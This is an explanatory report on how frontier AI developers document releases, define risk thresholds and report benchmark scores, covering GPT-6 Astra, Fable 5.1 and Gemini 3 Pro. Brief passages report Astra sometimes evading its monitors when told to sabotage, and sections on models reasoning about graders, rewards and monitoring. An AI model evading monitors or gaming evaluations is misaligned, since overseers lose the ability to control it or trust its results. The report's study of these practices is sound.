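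Google DeepMind split its account of Gemini 3 Pro across three documents. The short model card gives the model's intended uses, limits and safety results, and reports that the model reached none of Google's capability thresholds, which the company calls Critical Capability Levels. The Frontier Safety Framework report defines those levels and explains why the company judged release acceptable. A methodology supplement explains where the scores came from and notes that some scores for other companies' models are those companies' own figures. Samadi considers the case strong for someone who reads all three documents, but worries that many people will see only the model card.

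The three documents also have different dates. Samadi dates the framework report to November 2025 and the model card to May 2026, but *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) cites a Gemini 3 card consulted in December 2025. Google has probably revised the card since then, and the framework report may not reflect the revision.

xAI's card for Grok 4.1 dates from November 2025. Mamirov and colleagues found that this card concentrated on refusals, resistance to adversarial prompts, dual-use risks, and data and training. They even gave xAI about 80% of the available points for completeness, similar to Anthropic, though they counted blog posts and other web pages as well as cards. Although Campsie and colleagues consider Grok 4.6 the first Grok model with extensive documentation, it would be misleading to describe everything before it as undocumented, and a map should have a separate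 column for each Grok release.

| Developer | Release | Start with | Then read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | System card | August Risk Report, scaling policy, compliance framework |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Safety & Preparedness Report | Advanced AI Scaling Framework |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | System card, including changelog and appendices | Preparedness Framework |
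| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | Frontier Safety Framework report | Model card, methodology supplement |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Model card | Risk Management Framework |

### Many headings for one subject

Searching for a particular heading often fails because developers name their sections differently. Mamirov and colleagues examined documentation for five frontier models (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5) and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. After using text-matching software to group names that referred to the same subject, they counted 97 labels for usage information, 52 for evaluation, 38 for training and eight for licensing.

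These figures overstate the problem for someone comparing only frontier developers. Nearly all the documents in the sample came from Hugging Face, and the study gives no separate count for the five frontier models. The software may also have grouped sections that a reviewer would want to keep apart. For example, instructions for running a model and a list of prohibited uses could both count as usage.

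Frontier developers use different names for similar material. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic discusses the model's reasoning about grading under "Verbalized grader awareness". OpenAI covers this subject under "Verbalized Metagaming", which also includes reasoning about rewards and monitoring. OpenAI revised the naming in that section six days after publishing its card. Searching for "grader" or "graded" will work better than searching for either developer's heading.

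Mamirov and colleagues also recorded which subjects were missing. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation, and about 60% covered bias and unsuitable uses. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs. The researchers write that several critical subjects fell below 50%, but interpretability is the only one for which they give a figure that low in the text.

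They then scored 50 models, using language models as judges. Each subject was worth up to four points per model, so the 50 models could lose at most 200 points on each. The largest losses were for deception (148 points, or 74% of the maximum), hallucinations (124, or 62%) and child safety (116, or 58%).

The totals are less useful for comparing subjects that carry different weights. Results from red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, were worth one point per model, so developers would have lost only 50 points in total if they had all omitted them. A reviewer looking for what is most often missing should therefore count missing answers before applying any weights. Anyone borrowing the scheme as a list of questions should also use the published table of subsections, which has 36 entries, though the text mentions 23.

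### Safety wording in open-weight model cards

Model cards for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, vary a lot depending on who writes them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 376 had fields specifically about safety. Only 106 referred to an acceptable use policy, which tells users what they may not do with the model.

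The researchers searched the cards for safety terms based on a list of risks from NIST, the US standards agency. Terms about information security appeared in the cards for 288 models, terms about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for 256, and terms about harmful bias for 183. Meta's and Google's cards tended to contain more of these terms than cards for Alibaba's Qwen models. When the researchers used software to compare the cards' overall wording, several developers' cards formed distinct clusters, while those of many other developers were more scattered.

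The number of downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related terms a model card contained (R² below 0.01). Every model in the sample was among the 500 most popular, so this result doesn't show whether popular models have better documentation than obscure ones. It does suggest that, among widely used models, a reviewer can't rely on user demand to produce a thorough card.

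Counting keywords can't show whether a developer tested anything. The word "cyberattack" counts the same whether the developer reports a test, gives a general warning or admits that it did no testing. Long cards can also contain more keywords because of their length. Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections contain a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" but no named test, no description of the failures the developer saw and no explanation of when the safeguards stop working. A card with such a section could score well on keywords and still leave most of a content map empty.

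A count can also miss information in other documents. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues excluded it because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, so counting the policy would raise the share of models with one from 21.2% to about 40%. The lower figure better reflects what someone reading the card would find, while the higher one better reflects which policies exist. In a content map, the entry for Qwen would name the policy and note that the card has no link to it.

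### Tracing a release decision through three developers' documents

A good way to test a content map is to use it to find out who decided to release a model and on what evidence, because this information is rarely in one place.

For Fable 5.1, a reader would start with section 1.5 of Anthropic's card, where Anthropic writes that outside evaluators contribute to its risk determinations and launch decisions. It refers readers to section 5 of its compliance framework for details of how it consults them. In section 2.1.1 of the card, Anthropic explains that it determines a model's risk level from the capabilities of the version it plans to release and the trend in earlier versions.

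Section 2.2.2 contains some of the evidence on biological and chemical weapons. Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. One chemistry expert gave it 0, and nobody gave it 4. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the threshold for replacing rare experts, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

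The evidence is therefore fairly easy to find, but these sections identify the decision-maker only as "we", and the table of contents has no heading on approval. The next step for a reviewer is to check whether the scaling policy or the compliance framework assigns the decision to a particular role or committee.

OpenAI began describing Astra before it published the card. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the previous night, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the preceding few days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the plan for access, in which a group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities first and wider defensive access would follow.

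In the September card, OpenAI confirms that Astra reached the Critical level and describes the protections it added, such as stricter isolation, encryption of model files and monitoring of all tool use. OpenAI also reports that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when testers instruct it to carry out sabotage. The safety overview gives the company's case for the launch but doesn't name who approved it.

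The next document to check is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to Samadi, it refers to internal Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports, which assess the remaining risk and the limits of the safeguards. These reports would probably show the reasoning behind the decision better than any public document, but OpenAI generally doesn't publish them in full.

Readers of the Gemini 3 Pro model card have to go to the framework report to learn what Google's thresholds mean and why the company considered release acceptable. The assessment covers weapons, cybersecurity, machine learning research, and harmful manipulation. In describing these documents, Samadi gives the basis for the decision but does not say who approved it, and lists approval records among the things developers often keep private.

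The reviewer can now fill in the evidence for all three developers. Under "who decided", the reviewer can so far enter only the company itself and note which framework to check next. The evidence that matters most to the decision differs by developer. Google released a model it judged to be below all its thresholds, so the quality of its capability tests matters most. OpenAI released a model that had reached its Critical threshold, so its case depends heavily on whether the safeguards work. Anthropic treated its model as having crossed one biological and chemical threshold but not the next, so a reviewer has to examine both the tests and the safeguards.

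### Whether developers should use a common arrangement

Some differences between documents reflect differences between models. GPT-4o could speak, so OpenAI had to discuss whether the model might imitate someone's voice without permission. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed users its reasoning, so Anthropic had to discuss whether that reasoning reflected how the model actually reached its answers. After what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, the company developed tests of whether Astra would try to contact other AI agents. A fixed template written a few years earlier would probably have had no section for any of these subjects.

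How a developer releases a model also affects what its documentation needs to cover. Chae and colleagues propose a template for open-weight models only, because the developer can't monitor or control what people do with a model after they download it. The template asks which other models influenced the new one, for example by generating its training data. Without that information, someone adapting the model can't tell where its safety behaviour came from. Samadi also sees no need for a universal template, as long as readers can connect each safety claim to its evidence.

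The main argument for a common arrangement is that organisations need to compare products. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, argues that the lack of a standard structure can confuse organisations that want to compare AI products with their own needs and tolerance for risk. It proposes a machine-readable format and an identification number for each known safety hazard, like the numbers security researchers already use for software flaws. A reader could use these numbers to follow one problem through several documents, whatever headings the developers used.

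Supporters of a standard disagree about how much it should contain. Mamirov and colleagues suggest a core of 20 to 30 fields. Yang, Wen and colleagues propose 217 items in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025), arranged in eight groups and drawn from 240 popular open-source projects and existing guidelines. They judge how much documentation is enough partly by how often projects include each item. This makes their standard realistic, but it could give little weight to subjects that are important for safety if most projects neglect them.

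Mamirov and colleagues argue against more ambitious standards because a completely new standard would add to the confusion of existing ones, and an international legal standard might require only what every country could accept. They also recognise that developers could write their documents to earn points on a scoring system without becoming more open.

A short common index would avoid most of these problems. Each developer could arrange its documents as it liked, but would publish a table showing where it answers a shared set of questions and which ones it leaves unanswered. Reviewers would then have a content map without each having to build one. They would still have to read the passages, because a developer could cite a general warning that doesn't answer the question.

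## Comparing risk thresholds written in different terms

OpenAI rates models "High" or "Critical", Google DeepMind checks models against "Critical Capability Levels", and Anthropic writes that a model has "CB-1" capabilities. All three labels refer to capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which a developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. A reviewer can't match the labels by name or rank, because the thresholds measure different things and lead to different actions.

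### Five questions for each threshold

Thresholds are easier to compare once the reviewer splits each one into five parts. The examples here come from the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

1. Which risk does it cover? OpenAI's threshold covers biological and chemical weapons. Google groups these with nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI handles separately.
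2. Does it concern what the model can do, or the harm it would add? OpenAI's concerns capability: the model gives "novices" with basic technical training enough help to create a known threat.
3. What is the baseline? OpenAI compares the model's help with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.
4. What evidence triggers it? OpenAI runs automated tests with scores it has set in advance, and can add deeper studies such as expert red teaming. The decision also reflects "holistic judgment", so a test score alone doesn't settle it.
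5. What follows? OpenAI must have strong security controls, and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company.

Baselines are easy to overlook and can differ within one framework. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement if it is as useful to each OpenAI researcher as a capable mid-career engineer, measured against how those researchers worked in 2024. The definitions of the cyber thresholds include no baseline, although OpenAI only tracks a risk if the harm was not possible with the tools of about 2021. An old baseline makes a threshold easier to cross, because the model's measured benefit includes help that people can now get elsewhere.

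### The terms and their dates

The table gives the main terms and the version each comes from. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions of its framework since May 2024, so a term without a version number can be ambiguous.

| Developer | Framework | Terms | What the terms rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | High, Critical | Capability |
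| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, undated | Tiers 1 to 3 | Capability |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels | Added harm, in version 3.0's cyber threshold |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, replaced February 2026 | AI Safety Levels, such as ASL-3 | Strength of safeguards |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3, May 2026 | CB-1, CB-2 | Capability |
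| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, 2026 | Risk categories, such as high | Risk before safeguards, then remaining risk |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Maximum answer rates | Behaviour with safeguards on |

Anthropic's old and new labels don't correspond one to one. In version 2.2 of its policy, ASL-3 was a set of safeguards, and the capability that required them had a separate name. The newer label, CB-1, names a capability. Someone comparing a 2025 card with a 2026 card therefore needs to match CB-1 with the older capability threshold for helping people who have basic training, and look up separately which safeguards applied.

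Frontier AI developers have used the word "Critical" in at least three ways. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes Critical capability as opening "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm", while High capability makes existing pathways worse. Google DeepMind uses "Critical" for every main threshold in its framework, including one that resembles OpenAI's High. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which the company has since replaced, classified a model as critical-risk if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario.

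xAI's approach is the hardest to translate. In August 2025 it accepted a system for release if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. That figure measures how well the safeguards work, and a very capable model could meet it by refusing. xAI has released several models since then, so a reviewer should look for a newer version before relying on the figure.

OpenAI uses two sets of risk levels for its own models. Its *Preparedness Framework* uses High and Critical, while its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, uses numbered tiers. For cyber and biological risks, Tier 2 closely follows the wording of High, and Tier 3 closely follows the wording of Critical. Tier 1 has no counterpart because OpenAI removed the levels "low" and "medium" from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. Although they describe these capabilities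 similarly, the two documents define severe harm differently. In the Preparedness Framework, it means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the Frontier Governance Framework, it includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

### How one model can cross one cyber threshold and miss another

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) compares the cyber thresholds of three companies. The table summarizes the comparison.

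| | OpenAI High | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version compared | 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Type | Capability | Added harm | No threshold |
| What a model must do | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | – |
| Baseline | None stated | The same attacks without generative AI | – |

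Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy described a worrying level of cyber capability but left the exact threshold and the safeguards undecided, and the next version, 3.0, dropped the category.

Anterola and colleagues think that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, but a model could cross only one of them. For example, a model that can break into a medium-sized company's network from start to finish without help would meet OpenAI's definition of High, whatever criminals do with it. But if criminals can already break into plenty of networks and are held back by the difficulty of collecting and laundering ransoms, the model would add little harm and might stay below Google DeepMind's threshold.

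Conversely, a model might be unable to complete an attack alone but help skilled attackers so much that losses rise steeply. That model could cross Google DeepMind's threshold, but whether it would cross OpenAI's is unclear, because OpenAI gives automation only as an example of how a model might remove bottlenecks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold for either model to cross.

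OpenAI's Critical threshold is even harder to match. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. The paper found no equivalent at the other two companies. On 1 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to receive this rating from OpenAI. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, a specialised model for security researchers followed in November. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High. If a Google or Anthropic model has no matching rating, that is not evidence that it is weaker than Astra.

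### Whether later revisions change the comparison

The paper appeared in July 2026 but uses version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which the company had replaced with version 3.1 in April. A note added to the version 3.0 announcement says that version 3.1 introduces Tracked Capability Levels "in certain domains" (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to Frontier Risk's newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk becomes significant but is still below a Critical Capability Level. Google DeepMind also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced groups that don't work for a state.

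A yes-or-no comparison with OpenAI's High is therefore out of date wherever Google DeepMind has a tracked level, because a model could be High at OpenAI and reach only the tracked level at Google DeepMind. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks separately against the two kinds of level. Before using the paper's table for a model released after April 2026, a reviewer should replace the Google DeepMind column with the cyber wording in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, and check whether the cyber domain has a tracked level.

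The Responsible Scaling Policy does seem to have no cyber threshold, as Anthropic's entry indicates, since the September card for Fable 5.1 still covers cybersecurity outside the chapter on that policy. But it would be wrong to conclude that Anthropic has no cyber policy, because the paper compares only one of its two frameworks. When Anthropic announced the other, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, it listed cyber offence among the risks covered. Anthropic also restricts cyber requests in practice, for example by rerouting most of them from Opus 5.5 to an older model.

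OpenAI's terms may change soon. Free Press Journal reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). OpenAI's September post on Astra still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version.

### Expected harm as a common unit

Anterola and colleagues propose translating both kinds of threshold into expected harm. For each way of attacking, they multiply three numbers:

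expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI, subtract, and add up the differences for all the kinds of attack. The total is the harm the model adds.

The figures in the next table are invented for illustration. They describe one kind of ransomware attack and a model that doubles the attackers' chance of success.

| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm |
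| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the model | 1,000 | 2% | $500,000 | $10 million |
| With the model, few users | 1,500 | 4% | $500,000 | $30 million |
| With the model, many users | 200,000 | 4% | $500,000 | $4 billion |

The model adds $20 million of harm a year with few users and $3.99 billion with many. If a reviewer took "severe scale" to mean $1 billion a year, the model would cross a threshold based on added harm only if it were widely used. A threshold based on capability would give the same result in both cases, because the model's capability is the same.

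The method accounts for access by multiplying the harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public interface. It is lower when the developer vets users, and can be higher when anyone can download the model, because users can then copy it and remove its safeguards. The method is therefore useful for comparing ways of releasing a model as well as different models.

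The invented example also shows a weakness of expected harm as a unit. It treats many small losses and one disaster of the same total size as equal, although a framework for catastrophic risk exists mainly to prevent the disaster. The example's $4 billion comes from 8,000 attacks costing $500,000 each. The researchers use the $1 billion figure in California's SB 53 as a benchmark, but that figure applies to a single incident, and each of these attacks is far smaller. The paper acknowledges this mismatch.

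### How far to trust the paper's cyber figures

The researchers say all the settings in their cyber model are their own illustrative estimates, though some have outside support. They start from about $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime losses, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, so the choice of starting figure matters a lot. They cite no source for the exposure factors.

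With these settings, the researchers find that added harm would stay below $1 billion a year only if restrictions cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would allow. That implies roughly $67 billion of added harm under public access. If cybercrime losses were only $100 billion and the added harm shrank in proportion, it would still be about $13 billion, so the finding that harm under public access exceeds $1 billion holds even if the starting figure is much too high. The paper's figures can't show whether vetting users would be enough, because that depends on the exposure factors.

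The proposed minimum threshold for cyber uses a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, rather than the dollar estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the whole attack in none of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 2 and Claude Mythos Preview in 6. The researchers would require stronger safeguards once a model's success rate with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens is distinguishable from zero. Higher levels would cover models that find flaws on their own and models that break into well-protected networks.

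The researchers try to keep one lucky run from triggering the rule by requiring the lower end of the success rate's confidence interval to be above zero. This doesn't work with the interval they chose, the Clopper–Pearson interval, because its lower end is above zero after even one success. For example, one success in 10 attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%. The rule is therefore the same as "at least one success", and a model is more likely to trigger it the more often someone tests it. Setting a minimum success rate above zero would solve this problem. The researchers also propose fixing the number of attempts in advance, which makes results comparable but doesn't solve it.

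### Biological weapons and automated AI research

The researchers apply the same formula to biological weapons but find too little evidence to support a figure. Cybercrime happens often enough for surveys to estimate its cost, but biological attacks are rare, so there is little data on how many people would attempt one or how often they would succeed. The method still helps identify what evidence is missing.

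Reviewers can compare thresholds by their wording, without a number. OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 match fairly well, since both concern helping people with basic training to make known weapons. The next levels up match less well. Anthropic's CB-2 concerns a model that could replace the rare experts needed to make new weapons. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it either enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or completes the whole process of making a known or new one with laboratory equipment and no human help.

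A model might reach OpenAI's Critical level but not CB-2 if it helped an expert make a breakthrough without being able to replace that expert, or if it ran an automated laboratory to produce a known agent. A reviewer who treated the two upper levels as equivalent would miss both cases.

For automated AI research, the researchers drop expected harm as the measure because faster progress could worsen many other risks without leading to one particular kind of damage. Instead, they would measure the normal rate of AI progress and check whether a model accelerates it. This resembles one of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement, which is met when a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. The researchers believe their version covers the wording of all three companies, which makes this the easiest of the three domains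 to harmonise. But such a test can confirm an acceleration only after it has begun, so OpenAI also has an earlier warning sign, a research agent that outperforms human scientists.

### What "cannot rule out" and similar verdicts mean

Developers often avoid saying plainly that a model has crossed a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, meaning that its tests had failed to show the capabilities were absent. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI believed that the model "meets" the threshold, which is a finding that the capabilities were present.

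The gap between the two comes partly from how the tests work. In its legal framework, OpenAI says that some evaluations can rule a capability out, but that a model that passes them may still lack it. A model might correctly answer every question about a dangerous task and still be unable to carry it out. OpenAI also says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. A model can therefore receive the full safeguards while it remains uncertain whether it has the capability.

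Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that Google's summary for that model also "cannot rule out various thresholds". Counting those thresholds as crossed would overstate what Google found, and counting them as not crossed would hide the doubt. A reviewer can avoid both mistakes by recording the finding and the response separately:

| Verdict | Finding about capability | What to check next |
| --- | --- | --- |
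| "Meets" or "reached" | Present, in the developer's judgement | Whether the required safeguards were in place by release |
| "Cannot rule out" | Uncertain | Whether the developer applied the safeguards anyway |
| "Treated as reaching" | Uncertain, or not stated | Which safeguards followed, and whether a finding came later |
| "Did not reach" | Absent, in the developer's judgement | How close the results were and how hard the testers tried |
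| "Low risk" | None | Which risk, over what period and with which safeguards |

"Low risk" is the most misleading of these when readers compare companies. Anthropic's "low" rating for misaligned models in August 2026 is an overall estimate of risk that takes safeguards into account, so a very capable model can be low-risk if it is well guarded. In OpenAI's cards from before April 2025, "low" was a level in the Preparedness Framework, which has not had a "low" level since then.

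The response can also be less strict than the framework suggests. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should halt further development of a model with Critical capabilities until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it introduced stricter security and monitoring for Astra, and paused internal work on the model that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI also paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a form of training, for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold. Version 2 doesn't contain a Critical standard, but stopping short of a full halt is consistent with the framework if the new requirements amount to one. A reviewer would have to check that against the section on safeguards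 for critical capabilities in the September post.

### Comparisons of whole frameworks

Translating thresholds takes time, so many readers will prefer an existing comparison. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies. Besides the five largest developers in this comparison, they are Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA. Anterola and colleagues summarise METR's counts:

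| Element | Policies that include it |
| --- | --- |
| Accountability mechanisms | 12 of 12 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 |
| How often to run evaluations | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 |

Three of the twelve policies therefore have no capability threshold to compare. The counts show only which elements each policy contains, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind would both count as having thresholds even though a model could cross one company's threshold and not the other's. The counts are also out of date, because METR's list includes Anthropic's version 2.2, Google DeepMind's version 3.0 and Meta's earlier framework, which have all been replaced.

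Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

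| Area | Best practices combined | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

Thresholds belong to risk analysis and evaluation, the area where the combined best practices score lowest. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues blame words such as "severe" and "acceptable" that have no measurable meaning. Such words also make thresholds hard to translate into common terms. For example, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on "severe scale", so a reviewer who wants a figure has to supply one. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make the consequences of crossing a threshold similarly vague, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the company kept its promise.

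The overall scores are a poor basis for ranking companies on thresholds. The gap between the median and the combined best practices is widest in governance, where companies could copy one another's arrangements for oversight and audits. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, which is unrelated to how they define dangerous capability. The researchers acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, that this involved judgement, and that companies may act differently from what they write. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, is the lead author of the risk management proposal on which the criteria are based. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that scored 34%.

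The study's detailed results are more useful than its totals because they include a score, quotations and reasons for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. A reviewer can look up how one company defines its thresholds and check the judgement against the text.

### Why developers keep their own terms

OpenAI has given the clearest explanation for keeping its own terms beside the legal ones. It wants the Preparedness Framework to advance the science of managing severe risks and to change as the company's practices change. The framework can therefore define catastrophe differently from the law and cover models regardless of how much computing was used to train them. When OpenAI published its legal framework, it called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, and the legal framework takes from that foundation the parts that regulations require.

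This is a reasonable argument for terms that go beyond the law, but a weaker one for terms that other companies don't share, since OpenAI could publish a translation of its levels as easily as it reworded them into tiers. Google DeepMind revised its definitions to reserve the strictest measures for the most serious threats, which is also a better reason to change a threshold's level than to use a different kind of threshold.

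The developers recognise a drawback of using separate terms. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's statement that its framework will protect society only if other organisations provide similar protection. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judge that the overall risk wouldn't meaningfully increase. To use this exception fairly, it would first have to decide whether the other company's model had crossed OpenAI's threshold, which again requires translating between thresholds written in different terms.

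By November 2026, OpenAI was itself proposing shared thresholds. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes an essay in which the company suggested basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. The main requirement for the first would be that people can still monitor the model. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* adds that OpenAI wants common standards so that cautious developers aren't at a disadvantage.

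Perplexity would give companies a common measure if they all calculated it on the same text and in the same way. But it measures general ability, and two models with equal perplexity can differ greatly in hacking or laboratory skills, depending on what else their developers trained them to do. Companies could use a shared perplexity threshold to decide when to start testing for particular dangers, though they would still need comparable thresholds for each danger.

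## Comparing test results reported under different conditions

Developers base threshold decisions partly on test scores and quote one another's scores to show how a new model compares. These scores depend on the test conditions as well as the model. GPT-6 Astra's score on one test rose by more than 35 points when the testers changed only the software around the model.

### A checklist for two results

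Before comparing two results, a reviewer should ask eight questions about them:

1. Do they come from the same version of the test? Anthropic's old and updated versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, give different scores for the same model.
2. Did the models get the same tasks? According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), xAI used only the text questions from the virology test, which normally includes images.
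3. Which version of each model did the testers use? Developers often test early versions, or "helpful-only" versions that they haven't trained to refuse harmful requests.
4. Did the models have the same tools, reasoning effort and memory? These depend largely on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test.
5. Were the safeguards on? If they were, a low score may reflect refusals.
6. Did the testers score the answers in the same way? On some hacking challenges, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 credit if any of 12 attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts would pass such a challenge 72% of the time.
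7. How uncertain is each result? A gap that is small compared with the uncertainty says little about which model is better.
8. Who ran the test, and could the developer stop them from publishing the result?

EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a community collection of test results, asks developers for more detail on the set-up, including the harness version, the limit on output length and the number of attempts.

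Results can sometimes be compared even when the test conditions differ. If a model scores higher under less favorable conditions, it is probably better at that task. But when a developer doesn't state a condition, the reviewer should record it as "not stated" rather than assume it matches.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games. A model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level, the testers compare the number of actions the model took with the median for people who completed that level. About 500 members of the public took part in the human tests.

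ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses on the same semi-private set of games. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and each model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. These features keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations (OpenAI calls this condensing "compaction").

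| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The runs behind the two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, used different reasoning effort settings as well as different harnesses. At the same effort, the adapter raised the score by at least 36 points and made the run cheaper. On the max setting, for example, the cost fell from about $26,000 to $17,000. With the adapter, effort made little difference to the score. The table has no uncertainty ranges, so the gap between 98.6% and 99.9% could be noise.

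ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison across developers. On that harness, Astra's lowest score was 17.5%, more than twice the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's lead over Sol therefore doesn't depend on which effort setting is used for Astra.

Most summaries gave the higher figure. OpenAI put 99.9% on its launch page and called the test saturated. The trading card for Astra on the Free Systems website also shows 99.9, with no note beside it about the harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW had published that comparison and later corrected it. Other writers gave both of Astra's scores. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom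 adapter*, started with the lower one, while Willison started with the higher one and explained the difference.

OpenAI had argued against the Standard harness before Astra came out. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness. It scored 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, and used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI recommends relying on tests that use these settings because ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, also use them.

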